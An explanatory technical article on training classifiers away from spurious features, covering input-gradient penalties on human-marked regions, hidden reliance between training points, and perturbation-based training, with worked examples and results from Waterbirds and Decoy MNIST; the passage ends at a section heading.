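# Training models away from unwanted features using human judgments of explanations and internal features

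## What is unwanted reliance, and why does training produce it?

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Unwanted reliance occurs when its predictions depend on a feature that its designers judge irrelevant to the task. The classifier can then score well on data that resemble its training set but fail when the feature no longer correlates with the label. Researchers have tried to correct this mainly by having people either mark the parts of an input that should not matter or inspect features inside the model and discard the ones they consider misleading.

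*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a well-known case in which a model meant to prioritize care for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. The paper gives the predicted outcome as hospital readmission, but in the original account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it was death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The project aimed to decide which patients could safely stay out of hospital, so a model with this rule would have turned away people who survived only because they had been admitted.

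The researchers on that project, in the mid-1990s, found the rule in a simple rule-based system and assumed that their most accurate models, which were neural networks, had learned it too. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by dropping the asthma field, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks contained. So they chose logistic regression, a less accurate method whose weights a doctor can read.

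A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but a model should rely on core features instead. In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma is the spurious feature, and signs of how ill the patient is, such as respiration rate, are core features. The example fits slightly imperfectly because asthma does affect risk, but it raises risk, while the data link it to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues note that an expert could either set the asthma term to zero or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Making a model insensitive to asthma would only remove the term's effect, not correct its direction.

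### Two features that fit equally well

Suppose each example has two binary features, a core feature c and a spurious feature s, and the correct label always equals c. In the training data, s happens to equal c every time. This training set is ambiguous because the two features predict the label equally well. It contains only two distinct inputs, one with both features at 1 and one with both at 0.

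A classifier on two binary features gives one answer for each of the four possible inputs, so sixteen classifiers exist. The training data fix two of these answers, leaving four classifiers with zero training error. Those four give different answers on a balanced set, where all four inputs are equally common and s therefore carries no information about the label.

| Classifier | Answer when c=1, s=0 | Answer when c=0, s=1 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on a balanced set |
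|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows c | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Follows s | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Answers 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Answers 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 75% |

The training loss averages a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers over the training examples. Inputs that never occur don't affect it, so all four classifiers have the same loss, and collecting more data of the same kind would not change that.

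The same holds for models with adjustable weights. If each feature is coded as −1 or +1, a model can compute the score w_c·c + w_s·s and predict the positive class when the score is above zero. Because c and s are equal throughout training, the score is (w_c + w_s)·c, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same loss. A penalty on the squared weights, a common remedy for underdetermined problems, contains no information about which feature should count. Here it favors (1, 1), which gives a score of zero whenever the two features differ.

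In practice, training on such data favors some solutions over others. Ross and colleagues built five-by-five-pixel images in which two rules separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corner pixels shared a color, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training from new random weights.

### When the correlation is 95 percent

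Most real data contain exceptions. In a set of 1,000 training examples, half from each class, the spurious feature s might match the label 95% of the time. Each example's group label records its class and its value of s. This gives four groups: 475 examples with both features at 1, 475 with both at 0, and two groups of 25 in which the features differ.

A classifier that follows s gets 950 of the 1,000 examples right and all 50 exceptions wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is 0%. In general, if a fraction λ of the examples are exceptions, such a classifier has average accuracy 1 − λ and worst-group accuracy zero, however small λ is. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a group that makes up 2.5% of the data can lower it by at most 2.5 points.

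The loss now favors c, since following c leaves no errors. But only 50 examples distinguish c from s, and a large network can also fit them by using s for most inputs and memorizing the exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a pattern consistent with this. They built a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard image network, ResNet-50, reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including that one. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and gender was the spurious feature,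 the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

Sixty percent is far above the toy classifier's zero, so the network was using the bird as well as the background. Reliance comes in degrees, and the measured amount also depends on the set-up. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.1% average and 69.1% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Part of the difference in the averages may come from how they were calculated. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the skewed training set, which keeps the average high when the rare groups fail.

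### Why training favors the spurious feature

The training procedure doesn't identify which features are spurious. Networks seem to rely on the features they can extract most easily, which causes unwanted reliance when a spurious feature is easier to extract than the intended one. One feature is called stronger than another if training leads the network to use it when both would fit the labels.

Measuring this requires looking inside the model. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called its internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those activations to predict some property of the input. Researchers train the probe separately, keeping the network fixed. If the probe predicts an object's color accurately, color is present in the activations in an easily readable form.

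Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes on networks trained with images of colored, textured shapes. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes recovered color much better than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, probes recovered shape better. Features ranked in the same order in untrained networks with random weights, where color was the easiest to recover and texture the hardest. In some layers, training made the less recoverable feature of the pair harder to recover than before, even though it predicted every label.

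Hermann and Lampinen's second experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half encoded an exclusive-or (XOR) feature, which depends on whether two bits differ and which no weighted sum can compute. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied the reliability of the easy feature and measured the network's use of each feature by testing it on data where the other was uninformative. After training on 256 examples, the network already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the loss favored the more reliable XOR feature.

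In the same experiment, probes could still read the easy feature fairly well from the activations even when it was useless for the task. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model's predictions depend on it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a proof for a closely related case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d coordinates, all −1 or +1. The label is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they agree, so the core feature is an XOR. The third coordinate is the spurious feature and equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. The model is a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a fresh batch of examples.

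Early in training, the network's outputs are near zero, and each weight moves according to how its input correlates with the label. The third coordinate has a direct correlation of 1 − 2λ, but neither of the first two correlates with the label on its own. A neuron therefore learns their XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already combine them in the right way. Both features then grow by a constant factor per step, but the spurious one has a head start that increases with the square root of d. The sign of the third coordinate soon determines nearly every prediction.

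Once the network is confident and correct on the majority of examples, those examples cause almost no further change in the weights, even though they would have taught the network the XOR if the spurious feature had been absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when exceptions are rare enough (λ must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows), accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This holds even after as many training steps as the network would need to learn the XOR on its own.

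The theorem doesn't cover a fixed exception rate λ, such as 5%. The evidence for that case comes from simulations and a calculation for a single idealized neuron. In the calculation, the spurious weight stops growing when the model's confidence in the spurious feature reaches 1 − λ, the rate at which that feature is right. After that, the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so with a fifth as many exceptions, the core feature grows about a third as fast. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the XOR and classified both the majority and the exceptions correctly. It also retained the spurious feature, with some neurons carrying that feature and others the core one.

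The theory covers a small network with binary inputs and one feature of each kind, and photographs are much messier. Still, it agrees with the 2020 experiments on the main point. The spurious feature persists after the network has learned the core feature, which matters for any attempt to remove the spurious one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the damage in deeper image networks is spread over the whole network. The early layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while the late ones mostly lose the core feature.

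### What people can supply

A person who knows that the background should not decide the species can supply information that the loss lacks. Each method compared here uses that information in one of three forms.

The first is a group label for every example, such as "waterbird, land background". Training methods can use these labels to give rare groups more weight. But someone has to know the spurious feature in advance and record it thousands of times, and Gourabathina and colleagues point out that such labels may be expensive, noisy or missing. The relevant groups can also change, as they did with new variants and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Group labels don't help on a fully ambiguous set, because the groups that would expose the problem are empty.

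An annotation mask marks the parts of one input that a person judges irrelevant, such as the background pixels of a bird photograph. To use this mask, the training procedure needs an explanation, which is a computed account of which parts of an input, or which internal features, affected a prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each input value changes slightly. For the score w_c·c + w_s·s, the input gradient is the pair (w_c, w_s). It distinguishes the weights (2, 0) from (0, 2), which the loss could not do. A gradient penalty uses this by adding a term to the training objective that grows with the model's sensitivity to the parts inside the mask.

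In the last form, a person judges a feature inside the model, and the judgment applies to every input. Caruana and colleagues worked with a model that adds up 56 terms, each of which depends on one or two patient attributes and can be shown as a graph. An expert who sees the asthma graph can delete that term, and this one decision covers all 14,199 patients in the data. Some other terms were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason, but wanted further investigation before editing those terms. A neural network has no such list of terms to inspect, so researchers have to extract one from its activations. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

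## How does penalizing input gradients on marked regions work?

In 2017, Ross and colleagues combined two existing ideas, human annotation and a penalty on input gradients, by penalizing the gradients only in regions people marked. In earlier work on annotator rationales, people pointed out the parts of an example that justified its label, and researchers used those choices to train support vector machines and certain text classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko did this for text in 2007, and Donahue and Grauman for images in 2011. In 1992, Drucker and Le Cun had proposed penalizing input gradients to improve accuracy on new data, but their penalty covered every input value equally. The version from Ross and colleagues works for any model whose output is differentiable.

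### The loss, term by term

Suppose there are N training examples with D input values each, and K classes. Let p_nk be the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and let y_nk be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix A holds all the masks: A_nd is 1 if a person judged input value d irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ1 Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ2 Σ_i θ_i²

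The term before λ1 is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The λ1 term is the gradient penalty. It sums the log probabilities of all classes, measures how fast this sum changes with input value d, keeps the result only where the mask is 1, and squares it. The λ2 term is ordinary weight decay on the model's weights θ_i.

The gradient penalty disappears if A contains only zeros, and the loss closely resembles Drucker and Le Cun's if A contains only ones. Annotators can mark a few examples and leave the masks for the rest at zero. Each example has its own mask because many features matter in some inputs and not in others. A single list of irrelevant columns would work for asthma in patient records, but not for a hospital tag that appears in a different corner of each X-ray.

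The loss penalizes large gradients in irrelevant regions rather than rewarding them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Closer to the boundary, the right gradient size for a relevant feature isn't known in advance, whereas for an irrelevant feature it is zero. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason for the same choice in later methods, which is that the importance of a relevant feature has no upper bound.

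The penalty is soft, meaning it discourages the model from using the marked values but doesn't forbid it. Deleting those values would be simpler, but it could remove useful information, because people draw masks imprecisely. A rough outline around a hospital tag may cover some lung. The model can still use a marked value if this lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty, so some unwanted reliance can survive too. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, note that for a broader family of penalties, a finite penalty weight need not enforce the constraint exactly.

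Input gradients are also quick to compute. This matters because the model changes at every training step, so each annotated example then needs a new explanation. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by changing the input many times and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. On digit images, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for input gradients, using unoptimized code on a laptop. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with input gradients.

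### Why training needs a second differentiation

Ordinary training uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so the training procedure must also find out how that derivative changes with the weights. Let g_d be the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to input value d. For example n, the derivative of the penalty with respect to weight θ_i is

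2 λ1 Σ_d A_nd · g_d · ∂g_d/∂θ_i

The last factor is a second derivative, taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a weight. Software computes all the g_d in one backward pass through the network, then differentiates through that pass. This produces the sum over d without storing the full table of second derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun called this double backpropagation.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, analyzed how much computing time the method takes. Penalizing the gradient of each class output separately multiplies the computing time by the number of classes. Ross and colleagues avoid this by summing the log probabilities first, so they differentiate only one quantity. Etmann also examined networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The input gradient jumps when a unit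 switches on or off, so the loss has discontinuities. Training on batches of examples reduces the instability these discontinuities might cause.

### What the penalty does in a linear model

The effect is easiest to see when the model computes a score z = w·x + b and the penalty applies to the gradient of z. That gradient is the weight vector w for every input, so the penalty equals

λ1 Σ_n Σ_d A_nd w_d² = λ1 Σ_d n_d w_d²

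where n_d is the number of examples in which someone marked input value d. This is a ridge penalty, the standard penalty on squared weights, restricted to the marked weights. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, rely on the same identity in a proof about linear models. It also shows a limit of linear models, which have a single weight for each feature. If people mark a feature in half of the examples, its weight gets half the penalty, and the model can't ignore the feature in those examples while using it in the others.

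In the earlier ambiguous set, with core feature c and spurious feature s, the loss depended only on w_c + w_s, and weight decay favored the weights (1, 1). Now suppose someone marks s in all N examples. If the sum of the weights stays at 2, training has to minimize λ2(w_c² + w_s²) + λ1 N w_s², and the solution is

w_s = 2λ2 / (2λ2 + λ1 N)

With λ1 = 0, w_s is 1, as before. When λ1 N is eight times λ2, w_s falls to 0.2 and w_c rises to 1.8. The spurious weight w_s approaches zero as λ1 grows but never reaches it, because the weight decay penalty is lower when the sum is spread over both features. Without weight decay, any positive λ1 would bring w_s to exactly zero. The model fits the training data equally well in every case, since c predicts every label that s does.

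### What it does with two classes

Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient of log probabilities, which adds a factor that depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, let p be the probability of the positive class and let z be the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. Adding them and applying the chain rule gives

∂/∂x_d [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x_d

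The penalty is therefore the squared logit gradient in the marked region, multiplied by (1 − 2p)². It is zero at p = 1/2, no matter how strongly the logit depends on that region. For logistic regression, where z is linear, it is the earlier ridge penalty with each example weighted by (1 − 2p)².

Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing only the log probability of the predicted class. In that case the factor is (1 − p)², where p is the predicted class's probability, and it behaves very differently:

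| Probability of the predicted class | Factor when both log probabilities count | Factor when only the predicted class counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

A network trained on an ambiguous dataset becomes confident on nearly every example. The summed version of the penalty stays active on these examples, while the other version fades as the model fits the data. Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable, with slightly more stable results for the sum. They suggested that the other version might suffer from discontinuities near the decision boundary. Its fading may also have contributed to the difference in stability.

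The formula shows that a model can lower its penalty by becoming less confident while still using the spurious feature. The cross-entropy limits this, since it rises when the correct class loses probability. With more than two classes, the classes' contributions to the gradient can also cancel. If z_j is the score for class j before conversion to probabilities, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is Σ_j (1 − K p_j) ∇z_j. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a marked pixel raises the second class's score and lowers the third's by the same amount, the penalty for that pixel is zero, although changing it would alter both probabilities. Even without cancellation, a zero gradient at the training inputs doesn't guarantee that the model ignores larger changes to the region.

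### Experiments with known confounds

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on three data sets in which they knew the unwanted feature. They used a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They set λ2 to 0.0001 and, in most cases, λ1 to 1,000.

Without masks, a network trained on Toy Color, a set of five-by-five images, always learned the corner-pixel rule and never the equally accurate top-row rule. When the masks marked the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. Ross and colleagues measured the switch by counting how many of the largest input gradients fell in each region across 1,000 test images. Over a wide range of settings, the network used a mixture of both rules. A complete switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 were enough when every minibatch, the group of 256 examples used for one training step, included annotated ones.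 If 50 annotated examples were spread at random, a minibatch would contain less than one on average, so most training steps would have no gradient penalty.

Masks could also reduce the amount of data needed. When they covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect this is because the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four colors, the four corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24 ways.

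For Iris-Cancer, they joined two unrelated tables, one with 4 measurements of iris flowers and one with 30 measurements from breast cancer cases. Each of the 100 combined examples paired a flower with a patient so that the iris species always matched the diagnosis. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. When they trained with those four columns marked, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Someone who knew about the problem could just delete the four columns, so the experiment is useful as a check that the penalty has the intended effect.

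Deleting columns would work less well on Decoy MNIST, a version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits in which the confound's position varies. Ross and colleagues added a four-by-four gray square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In training, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test set, the shade was random.

| Training | Test accuracy |
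|---|---|
| Original MNIST, no squares | 96% |
| Decoy MNIST, no masks | 55% |
| Decoy MNIST, all squares marked | about 96% |

Training accuracy on Decoy MNIST without masks was 99.6%, higher than the 98% on the original images, so the training results gave no sign of a problem. Adding the masks restored the accuracy the network had reached on clean images. These masks marked the squares exactly, because the researchers had placed the squares themselves.

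Ghitu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer of 512 units and found a large but incomplete recovery. Accuracy averaged over groups rose from 63.9% to 92.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. Performance dropped quickly when they moved the weight-decay setting away from its tuned value, while changing the share of images with masks made no visible difference. Weight decay may therefore have produced much of the improvement in their rerun. Weight decay alone can't explain the original result, because Ross and colleagues used the same weight-decay setting (λ2) with and without masks.

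The three confounds are easy to mark because they have clear locations. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual input values mean nothing to a person, as with the components of a word vector (a list of numbers that represents a word).

### Choosing the penalty weight

Researchers normally choose a setting such as λ1 by training models with different values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails when the validation data contain the same confound as the training data. On Decoy MNIST, if the squares in the validation set also predicted the label, a network that relied on them would score well, so this method would favor a λ1 of zero.

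Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ1 until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are roughly equal in magnitude. In their tests, accuracy on unconfounded data was highest at this balance, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats the recommendation. The rule needs no group labels, since both magnitudes come from the training loss. But equal magnitudes don't show that the model has stopped relying on the spurious feature, and testing this still requires data in which that feature is uninformative.

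If λ1 is much too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing. This can happen because, in the two-class formula, a model that outputs p = 1/2 for every input has no gradient penalty. The linear model above avoids this problem because the penalty does not apply to its core weight. In a neural network, marked and unmarked inputs pass through the same hidden units, so reducing sensitivity to one can reduce sensitivity to the other. Heo and colleagues observed that penalties on explanations can smooth the whole model in this way.

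Researchers who have some group labels can try to choose the penalty's weight using validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) did this for a related penalty, which reduces sensitivity to an estimated direction inside the network, and searched weights from 0.1 to 10 million. Validation results consistently overestimated test results but generally followed the same trend. The study attributes its main difficulty to mistakes in the labels of minority examples. These rare examples provide most of the information about the confound, so a few wrong labels can change which model looks best.

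### Finding other rules without masks

When nobody knows which regions to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which builds the masks from the model's own gradients. They first train a model without masks and compute its input gradient on every training example. They mark each input value whose gradient component is at least 67% as large as the largest one. They then train a second model with a penalty on its gradients at the marked values, so it has to find a different way to predict the labels. For the next round, they add the input values where the second model's gradients are largest to the masks. They stop when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, and a person then decides which of the models uses acceptable features.

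On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected if the data contain only two accurate rules. But Ross and colleagues had raised λ1 from 1,000 to a million for that round, and such a large penalty can ruin accuracy no matter how many rules remain. On Iris-Cancer, later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, with smaller gradients for the iris measurements. On Decoy MNIST, after one round of automatic masks, the model was as accurate as a network trained on clean images. By the last round, though, some explanations highlighted the gray squares again.

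They also used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. A model with a new explanation isn't necessarily better, and without trustworthy test data, a person has to judge which model to choose.

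The procedure works only if the first model leaves some accurate rule unused. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives a simple case where the procedure fails. One class has two positive coordinates and the other has two negative ones, so either coordinate is enough to separate them. The network learns a diagonal boundary, with large gradients for both coordinates everywhere. After one round, the masks cover the whole input. From then on, the penalty applies equally to both coordinates, so it doesn't push the next model toward using one rather than the other. The weights (1, 1) in the earlier linear example would cause the same failure.

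To fix this, Ross trains several models at once and penalizes similarity between their input gradients. For gradients v and w, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them, (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w)), with a tiny constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles. For linear models, this solves the two-coordinate problem. If training points fill both quadrants, an accurate model can't have a negative weight on either coordinate. Then v·w is a sum of two nonnegative terms, and it is zero only if no coordinate has a positive weight in both models. One model must therefore use the first coordinate and the other the second.

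Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, tried the method on data with eight input values, where any of four rules, each using its own pair of values, predicted the training labels. Logistic regression reached 99% training accuracy but only 49% to 75% on test sets that each followed one rule, because it had mixed the rules together. Four networks trained jointly with the similarity penalty nearly recovered the four separate rules. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), which uses a later version of the method, reports that on two-dimensional examples, retraining from new random weights gave essentially identical models, while the penalty gave clearly different ones.

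The penalty is harder to apply to images. Some pixels never change across a data set, and the networks can satisfy the penalty by developing large, unrelated gradients for those pixels while using the same feature to classify. Two networks can also use alternate pixels of the same object, which makes their gradients perpendicular without making their rules usefully different. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez suggest first compressing the images into a small number of learned features and applying the penalty to those.

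*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) identifies a more basic problem. Two classifiers can depend on statistically independent features and still have input gradients that are not perpendicular, because the gradients also depend on how the features combine to form the input. When this happens, even a perfect solution to the penalized training problem may not be the second classifier the researchers wanted.

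## Why can a model pass the gradient penalty and still use the marked region?

An input gradient describes what happens when an input value changes slightly, but many spurious features change in one large step. A hospital tag, for example, is either in the X-ray or not. Suppose a spurious feature s takes only the values 0 and 1, and a model computes the output

f(s) = 3s² − 2s³

The function f(s) = 3s² − 2s³ has slope 6s(1 − s), which is zero at s = 0 and s = 1. If s takes only these two values in the training examples, and people mark it as irrelevant in every one, the gradient penalty is zero. Yet s alone determines the output, because f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The output rises between the two values, where there are no training examples.

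This is hidden reliance, meaning that the model's use of the region still changes predictions but no longer shows in the explanation that training checks. Increasing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. Penalizing the gradients of log probabilities, as the original loss does, doesn't help either. With a logit of 10f − 5, for example, those gradients are also zero at both values.

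A network can build a similar step with only two ReLUs. The function 2·relu(s − 0.25) − 2·relu(s − 0.75) is flat up to 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.75 and stays there. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, which total at least 8 for these two units, not counting the offsets. On an ambiguous set, a single unit that passes on the core feature c gives the same outputs with a total of 2. The gradient penalty is zero for both solutions, so only weight decay favors the core feature.

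Heo and colleagues saw this in a three-layer network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary ran vertically past each training point but curved between the points. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

### Two theorems about the gaps between training points

Heo and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to analyze the problem. After a Gaussian process is fitted to data, its average function is the prediction. Its length scale sets how far an input must move before the output can change much, so longer length scales mean smoother functions. They consider a regression with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is irrelevant. Let r be the average inverse squared length scale, which is small when the functions are very smooth.

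Theorem 1 covers the gradient penalty. It assumes that the slope along x₂ is exactly zero at every training point, and then considers a shift of x₂ by δ:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

The symbol Θ means a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The output still changes with x₂ even though the slope constraint holds perfectly. The remaining way to reduce this change is to make r very small, but that also smooths the function along x₁, which limits how well the model can use the core feature. A Gaussian process could avoid this by having a separate length scale for x₂, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks usually offer only overall smoothing, such as weight decay.

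The inequality is more useful as a statement about scaling than as a strict bound. Reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of f, so no positive lower bound on this difference can hold for all data sets. The proof also averages over length scales while treating a term that depends on them as constant, and it assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to the training points.

Theorem 2 covers training on altered inputs. An input counts as covered if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. Let C be the largest distance, measured along x₂, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. Then

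|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · r · δ_max · f_max

where δ_max is the farthest that any input lies from the training data along x₂, and f_max is the largest output. The smoothness term r is still there, but a small C can now keep the change small without heavy smoothing. However, C describes the result of training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular method will achieve a small C.

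Neither theorem applies directly to neural networks or to images with thousands of marked pixels. The closest result for networks is for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. If the gradients for the marked inputs are zero at the training points, moving those inputs changes the output by at most an amount that scales with the distance moved times the sum of the squared weights. This limit explains how weight decay can restrain hidden reliance on the marked inputs, but it doesn't prove that a network with large weights will have any.

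### Training on altered inputs

Perturbation training changes the marked region and requires the model to keep giving the correct label. In the version from Heo and colleagues, the loss for an example x with label y and mask A is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + A·ε), y)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, α weights the added term, and the maximum is taken over all changes ε that move each input value by at most κ. Multiplying by the mask leaves the unmarked values unchanged. Finding the exact maximum is too hard when the model is a neural network, so they tried three approximations.

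The simplest method is to add random noise. At each step, the training procedure draws several samples of Gaussian noise, adds each one to the marked values and averages the resulting losses. This takes little compute, but random samples rarely come close to the most damaging change.

A worst-case search looks for that change directly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the marked values, moves them a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has moved more than κ. After seven steps, the model trains on the altered input. The search can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse change elsewhere.

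Interval bounds avoid the search. The procedure replaces each marked value x with the range from x − κ to x + κ and leaves unmarked values as single numbers. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. It computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, so no allowed change can produce a higher loss.

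The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores dependencies between units. If two units both compute relu(s) and s lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate over layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. They also widen the ranges gradually during training.

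The radius κ matters as much as the choice of method. In the earlier example, for an input with label 1 and s = 1, moving s to 0.9 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.972, so training with κ = 0.1 would barely discourage the model from using s. Moving s to 0.5 lowers the output to 0.5. Once κ exceeds 0.5, the ranges of s for the two classes overlap, and no function of s alone can classify every point in both ranges correctly. Heo and colleagues found a similar dependence on κ in a digit data set, where the worst-case search gave average accuracy of 19.1% with κ = 0.1, 62.5% with κ = 1 and 74.6% with κ = 2, but only 57.0% with κ = 5.

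On skin images, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, the worst-case search 4.9 times, and the search combined with the gradient penalty 7 times.

### Many irrelevant inputs

Perturbation training can also fail when the marked region is large. In Proposition 1, Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to the target y, and one core input equal to y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The fitted model gives each irrelevant input the weight 1/(D + K) and the core input the weight K/(D + K). With K = 10, the weights are as follows:

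| Irrelevant inputs (D) | Weight on the core input | Total weight on irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the model averages D irrelevant inputs, their noise cancels out, leaving a variance of only 1/D. Once D is larger than K, the average predicts y better than the core input does. An image background can contain thousands of pixels that all carry the same information.

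Heo and colleagues present this as a drawback of perturbation training and a reason to add the gradient penalty, but the two methods have the same effect in a linear model with squared error. Noise of variance v in the marked inputs raises the expected loss by v times the sum of their squared weights, which is the gradient penalty with weight v. Both methods give the irrelevant inputs a total weight of D/(D + vK). In practice, they differ in how large v can be. With D = 1,000 and K = 10, a penalty weight of 1,000, as in most of the 2017 experiments, reduces the total to 0.09. The strongest noise that Heo and colleagues tried had a standard deviation of 2, so v = 4 and the total is 0.96.

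The result also depends on the noise being independent for each input. If all D inputs shifted together by the same random amount, averaging wouldn't cancel the noise, and the core weight would be K/(1 + K), or 0.91, for any D. An exact worst-case search would also shift them together in a linear model. For deeper networks, Heo and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difficulty of finding the worst change among so many inputs.

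### The 2023 experiments

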